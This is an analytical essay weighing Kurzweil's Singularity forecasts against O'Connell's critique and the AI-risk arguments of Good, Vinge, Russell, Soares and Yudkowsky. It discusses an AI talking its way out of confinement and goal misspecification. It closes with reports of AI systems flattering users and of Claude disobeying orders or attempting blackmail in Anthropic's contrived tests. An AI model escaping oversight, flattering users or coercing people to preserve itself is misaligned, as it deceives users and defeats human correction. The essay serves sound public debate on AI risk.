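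In the same essay, O'Connell says transhumanism is interesting less as a set of predictions than "as a religious idea". A reader can accept this without having an opinion on whether the Singularity will arrive in 2045. O'Connell went much further in a December 2025 column for The Irish Times, *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* It starts with the podcaster Joe Rogan's suggestion that Jesus might come back as an artificial intelligence, since he was born of a virgin and "what is more virgin than a computer?" O'Connell observes that a large company would own this messiah, which would make the second coming "the market made god". He then says superintelligence is "hardly more plausible than the second coming itself" and calls it a chimera that helps AI companies raise money.

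O'Connell's joke about the market is good criticism, but his claim about plausibility doesn't follow from it. He defines superintelligence as "fully sentient", yet a machine could out-think people at nearly everything without feeling anything, so doubts about machine consciousness don't count against the possibility of such a machine. His other evidence is that the companies have no apparent path to profit. But a technology can work even if its investors lose money, as many investors in Victorian railways did.

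### Testing the forecast

Part of Kurzweil's vision cannot be tested. Bess, in *Appendix L*, compares his cosmic purpose with Teilhard's and calls such visions "neither verifiable nor falsifiable". That criticism is fair about the cosmic purpose, but anyone can check in 2029 whether the machine he predicts exists.

Vaguer claims about the Singularity are harder to check. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed threshold or set date, and defines it as the point where AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. That could happen without the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts, so Altman could be right even if Kurzweil is wrong.

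Some of Kurzweil's predictions have been right. Becker reports that in 1990 Kurzweil expected a computer to beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 1999 he correctly predicted that drones would be common in war by 2009. In 2010 he scored his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower. Such scores depend heavily on how strictly the predictions are marked, and they rise with each easy prediction included. Suppose that out of a hundred predictions, 55 come true on time, 30 come true partly or a few years late, and 15 fail. The score could be anywhere from 55 to 85 per cent, depending on how many of the partial and late ones are counted.

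Knowing which kinds of predictions Kurzweil gets right is more useful than a single percentage. His correct forecasts about chess and drones concerned computing and electronics. In 2009 he also predicted that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty, which Becker notes "doesn't seem to have worked out". A few examples can't settle the matter, but they suggest that his date for AI deserves more trust than his dates for changes to the human body.

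By late 2026 the first of these looks much less strange than it did in 2005, now that AI systems write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Whether Kurzweil will be right by 2029 depends on which of his standards one uses. Passing the Turing test is far easier than meeting his other standard, an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do".

The economist John Quiggin still disagrees. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, a post from October, Quiggin (2026) says that superhuman AI is like fusion power, always "20 years away". The comparison doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, whose date hasn't changed. It was 24 years away in 2005 and is three years away now. Most of the post reprints Quiggin's review of the 2005 book, in which he noted that industry plans for smaller transistors would yield perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. By Kurzweil's count,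 a dollar now buys more than eleven thousand times as much computing as it did then, so Kurzweil did better on this point.

Quiggin also argued that progress outside computing had become very slow, and this argument has held up well. He remarked that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, while anyone online could download shelves of books in minutes. He thought biotechnology had produced nothing recent to compare with penicillin or the Pill. Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines depends on progress in these slower fields.

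In 2005 Kurzweil expected scientists to finish reverse-engineering the human brain by the late 2020s, and he wrote of an "experience-beaming technology of 2029" that would let one person have another's sensations. Those dates are now close, but neither achievement looks near. The brain implants of 2026 mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Cochlear implants bring back hearing, and newer devices let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. These devices help patients a great deal, but they don't give a healthy person an extra layer of neocortex.

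Companies are working on joining people with AI. O'Connell notes in the Kirsch essay that Musk launched Neuralink in 2016 in the hope of eventual "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and Fortune lists Kurzweil as an adviser to another brain-interface company, Subsense. They have until 2045 on Kurzweil's timetable. If AI develops on schedule but the implants don't, people will face machines more capable than themselves and have no way to merge with them.

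## How does the Singularity lead O'Connell to the fear of superintelligent AI?

O'Connell calls himself a pessimist, and the fear of AI suited his temperament better than Kurzweil's hopes did. In a passage from the book that he adapted for Slate in February 2017, he turns away from the Singularity because people seem to him "less likely to be redeemed than destroyed" by their own ingenuity. He had begun to read that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity. He couldn't quite believe it, but this vision of the future at least appealed to him.

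O'Connell was also intrigued that the warnings came from people who had made fortunes out of technology. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", and Bill Gates could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Several new institutes were studying existential risk, which O'Connell explains as the risk of the whole species being annihilated. He went to Berkeley to find out what these people were afraid of. They shared much of Kurzweil's picture of the future, above all the belief that machines will one day far surpass people at nearly every mental task.

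### One premise, two endings

I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of this belief in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

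The argument is weakest at "and so on". A machine may be able to improve its successor, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the one before. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and every later redesign adds a fixed fraction r of the previous gain. If r is less than 1, the gains add up to a finite total:

total gain = 10 / (1 − r)

The machines never gain more than 20 units with r at 0.5, or more than 100 with r at 0.9. If r is 1 or more, their gains have no limit. We can't work out r from Good's definition. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who takes the intelligence explosion very seriously, acknowledges that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably", and he treats the economics of the process as an open problem.

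Good also said that the machine will be our last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation leaves out this condition, but *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993) includes it. Good was hopeful about this. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

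Vinge accepted Good's mechanism but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge used "Singularity" for the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, the point at which "our old models must be discarded". People can forecast only what they can model, and nobody can model a mind far beyond their own. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

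Good describes machines improving machines and Vinge describes a limit on human foresight, while Kurzweil promises that people will merge with the machines and share in their progress. Vinge had also considered something like this merger, which he called intelligence amplification. He had hoped it would be safer than building AI from scratch, but in the end he wasn't sure. Amplifying a few individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and a newly designed mind might be kinder than a human one, which evolved to treat competition as deadly.

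A machine that is far better than people at achieving goals could end disease if its goals match ours, but the same ability works against us if they don't. The intelligence explosion is about how capable the machine becomes, not what it will use that capability for. Two people can therefore agree with Kurzweil about every price curve and date and still expect opposite outcomes. O'Connell told Vice that some people predict both extinction if we fail to contain AI and utopia if we succeed, and that this isn't really a contradiction. He is right, because the two predictions depend on different conditions.

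Vinge doubted that anybody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years, which would be a few minutes for the masters, Vinge thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

### Nate Soares and the "default path"

In Berkeley, O'Connell met Nate Soares, a former Google engineer in his mid-twenties who had just become head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares began with the benefits. Once people had built a superintelligence, O'Connell reports, they could leave all further science and invention to it, and it might answer questions that had defeated scientists for centuries in days or minutes. Soares also hoped to run his own mind on something other than "this quantity of meat", meaning his brain,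 a hope that sounds very like Kurzweil's.

But he didn't expect to live to see it. "I do think that this is the shit that's going to kill me," he told O'Connell, and he meant everyone else as well. He said fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on AI safety, four of them in that building. Without people like them, he said, "the default path is surely doom".

The phrase "default path" stayed with O'Connell all morning. He later learned that in computing it means the list of directories an operating system searches for a program, and he decided that this was exactly the apocalypse a programmer would imagine. The observation is apt, but it makes Soares sound more fatalistic than he was. A default is also what happens if nobody changes the settings, and Soares had left Google because he thought people could still change them. He was "somewhat optimistic" that researchers would take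 the danger seriously as AI improved.

Soares defined the Singularity for O'Connell much as Vinge had, as "the point past which you expect you can't see", yet he claimed to see doom there. The two can be consistent, since a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result. However, the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, and Soares needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would work against us at all.

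### Stuart Russell and King Midas

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave O'Connell a reason for this fear. Russell showed him a 1960 passage in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, discussed machines that act too fast for people to intervene. Wiener warned that before starting such a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

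Russell's favourite illustration was King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food and his child. In Russell's modern version, someone orders a very powerful AI to eliminate cancer once and for all. The AI works out that the quickest way is to destroy every species in which cells could divide abnormally, and does so.

The order mentions only cancer, so the machine gives no weight to anything else, including the patients, when it compares plans. A medical programme that saved almost everyone but left a few tumours would score worse than an empty planet, which has none. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the machine never rebels. Russell insisted to O'Connell that the danger lay in people's failure to say clearly enough what they want.

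Russell's argument requires only a machine that is very good at achieving its goal, a goal that omits something people care about, and no chance to stop the machine in time, so it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's promises. Someone could accept it while believing that mind uploading is nonsense, that machines can never be conscious and that people shouldn't extend their lives. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, since Wiener made the same point five years before Good's paper. O'Connell's objections to merging with machines, and most of his comparisons with religion, therefore don't apply to Russell's argument.

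A machine clever enough to exterminate all life, as in Russell's story, would probably know that its owner hadn't meant that. But knowing what somebody meant is different from having it as a goal. A lawyer who exploits a badly drafted contract, for example, may know exactly what the parties intended. Still, the language models of 2026 usually understand what people mean by an order, so a purely literal reading of "eliminate cancer" now looks like an unlikely way for things to go wrong.

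Soares has since made an argument that avoids this reply. It appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Yudkowsky and which Konstantinou reviews in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that companies can train an AI to act helpfully without controlling what it ends up wanting, much as evolution shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception. They argue that most possible goals have no place for happy human beings, so they expect the AI's goals to have none either. Konstantinou objects that this confuses the range of possible goals with the goals training is likely to produce. He also doubts that an AI would seize all the power it could. Someone who wants to cross the street, he notes, doesn't need to conquer the city, even if doing so would make crossing slightly easier.

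### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

MIRI itself was at first hopeful about the Singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, its purpose was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Two years earlier, in a passage that Konstantinou quotes, Yudkowsky had written "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity" and added that he would side with the machines if he had to choose.

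Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he changed his mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In late 2002 he looked back at his AI designs of 1997 and realised what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He had grown up believing that "the Future was indestructible". Even after he began writing about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for people, he hadn't felt that the project could fail. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for going ahead had been.

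By Yudkowsky's account, the institute used the word "Friendly" before the fear of superintelligent AI took hold. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its official mission from its founding as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, but on his account this wording does not show that safety was the aim all along. The institute continued to organise annual Singularity Summits until 2012 and took its present name in 2013.

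Konstantinou reports that Becker thinks people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share the same faith in a godlike AI. Yudkowsky's history partly supports this, since he kept his belief in the machine's power and changed his mind only about what it would do. But he changed his mind the way people ought to about a technical claim, after finding a fault in his own designs, and he gave up a plan to which he had devoted his youth.

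### "A ludicrous binary eschatology"

O'Connell couldn't decide what to make of this. He writes in the Slate excerpt that the whole idea of existential risk sometimes seemed "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control" and "a ludicrous binary eschatology", in which bad code destroys us or good code saves us. At other times he was convinced that he was the deluded one and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right".

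The charge of narcissism is about motives, not whether the danger is real. Epidemiologists might also enjoy believing that the fate of the species depends on them, but a virus would still be dangerous.

"Binary" is a better criticism, because there are many possible outcomes between extinction and paradise. Vinge imagined several, including a world where people survive much as animals do now, at the mercy of something cleverer. O'Connell himself told Vice that he worried a lot about what his three-year-old son would do when AI had taken all the jobs, and that climate change was probably still the most frightening prospect.

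Soares could answer that the middle outcomes become less likely as the machine becomes more powerful. A slightly misguided official does limited damage because other people can object, delay or appeal. But if a machine can overcome all opposition, a small fault in its goals affects everything it controls. The argument for only two extreme outcomes therefore assumes that the machine has nearly unlimited power, and anyone who doubts this, as Konstantinou does, can still consider the middle outcomes possible.

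O'Connell's reasons for sometimes believing Soares are as doubtful as his reasons for dismissing him. He writes that the idea seemed "intuitively, poetically, mythologically right" because our species builds ingenious devices and destroys things. This expresses a mood, and people have also built ingenious devices that do good, such as those that purify water. O'Connell's pessimism is a reason to examine his fear more closely, just as Kurzweil's grief for his father is a reason to examine his optimism.

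### Kurzweil's answer to the danger

Kurzweil doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. In 2014 he replied to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in TIME's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI is already in one or two billion hands, whereas films show one or two groups fighting over it. He also pointed to biotechnology, where he counted 39 years without a significant problem since scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA.

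Ten years later, Kurzweil sounded more worried. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), he concedes that people will not be able to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, even if it explains them. He also expects military powers to race to build one, perhaps neglecting safety. He is still "cautiously optimistic" because AI has to win acceptance in the market at each step, which gives its makers strong incentives to make it useful. He also argues that AI will reflect our values because "in an important sense it will *be* us".

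The market does punish products that visibly fail their buyers, but only after people have tried them, and Wiener worried about machines that don't allow a second try. Putting AI in billions of hands protects against a single tyrant, but less so against a fault in the AI itself if all those people use the same few models. The Asilomar precedent is encouraging, though the scientists there were dealing with organisms that couldn't outwit them.

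Kurzweil's claim that "it will be us" depends on the merger, which he expects to begin only after machines have caught up with people. The claim also fits badly with his prediction, quoted in The New Republic, that AI development will make stunning progress by "cutting humans out of the loop." If machines design the machines and people can't follow their decisions, it is hard to see how the machines would have human values unless somebody had deliberately built them in at the start. Russell and Soares were trying to solve that problem.

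Kurzweil's other remedy is better government. He wants the powers of AI to be widely distributed, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, calls him "a master of all sciences except politics" and remarks that political systems have not been getting exponentially better at handling such challenges.

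### Is it really a fear of capitalism?

O'Connell later offered a different explanation of the fear. In his essay on Adam Kirsch for The New York Review of Books, he argues that Musk is unconsciously expressing a fear about capitalism when he worries about AI making people obsolete. O'Connell says the owners of capital make workers and communities obsolete by the way they use technology, which doesn't do this on its own. He also suggests that the dread of extinction by AI is a "sublimated horror at what we ourselves have done to the world", since we would suffer what we have inflicted on other species.

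He is largely right about jobs. A machine that can do a clerk's work could lead to a shorter week for the clerk or to dismissal, and the technology alone doesn't determine which. He had made a similar point in 2017, when he told The Millions that mass displacement of workers was a crisis "inherent in the logic of capitalism".

It is much weaker as an explanation of the fear of extinction. Even if O'Connell is right about Musk's unconscious, a fear can have a hidden cause and still be justified. Russell's cancer machine would be just as deadly in a state laboratory or a charity hospital, because the fault is in its goal. Capitalism matters in another way, by rewarding companies that release a system before they understand it. Rival armies have a similar incentive, as Kurzweil and Vinge both saw.

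O'Connell also calls human obsolescence a "category error", which repeats his earlier point that people are worth more than their computing power. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people would deserve to be replaced, but they could still be replaced, just as loggers cut down forests that are worth more than their timber.

These objections don't answer Konstantinou's political worry. He fears that alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want, will succeed, and that those people will be a handful of executives, investors and military leaders. Sam Altman raises much the same issue in Fortune when he asks "aligned to whose values?", a question that solving Russell's problem wouldn't answer.

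### What has changed since O'Connell's visit

Soares's count of fewer than ten safety researchers dates from about 2015 and is now out of date. The leading AI companies have safety teams, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The field did begin to take the risk seriously, as Soares had hoped, but the same companies went on building more powerful systems. MIRI now says that its efforts failed, that extinction is the default outcome and that all AI development should stop until somebody solves the alignment problem.

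Industry leaders have begun to say that the Singularity is already here. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Musk said in January that we had entered it, and that Altman agreed in July. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered it "as of January 1st", citing evidence that included a 50 per cent rise in new sign-ups. They mean that change has become very fast, which is part of what Vinge meant. But a company that can chart its growth month by month has not yet reached the point where its old models are useless, and no one has merged with a machine in Kurzweil's sense.

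People who share Russell's concern can now also point to the behaviour of existing AI systems. Konstantinou mentions that many flatter their users and reinforce their beliefs, even delusional ones. In simulations Anthropic designed to test how dangerous its systems were, its Claude model disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees.

The flattery looks more like King Midas than *The Terminator*. People want an assistant that helps them, but if a company rewards it for answers people like, it may learn to please them instead. Neither example is strong evidence that AI will cause human extinction, since flattery does limited damage and the blackmail took place in scenarios Anthropic had contrived. Soares's prediction concerns far more capable machines, whose mistakes nobody could correct.
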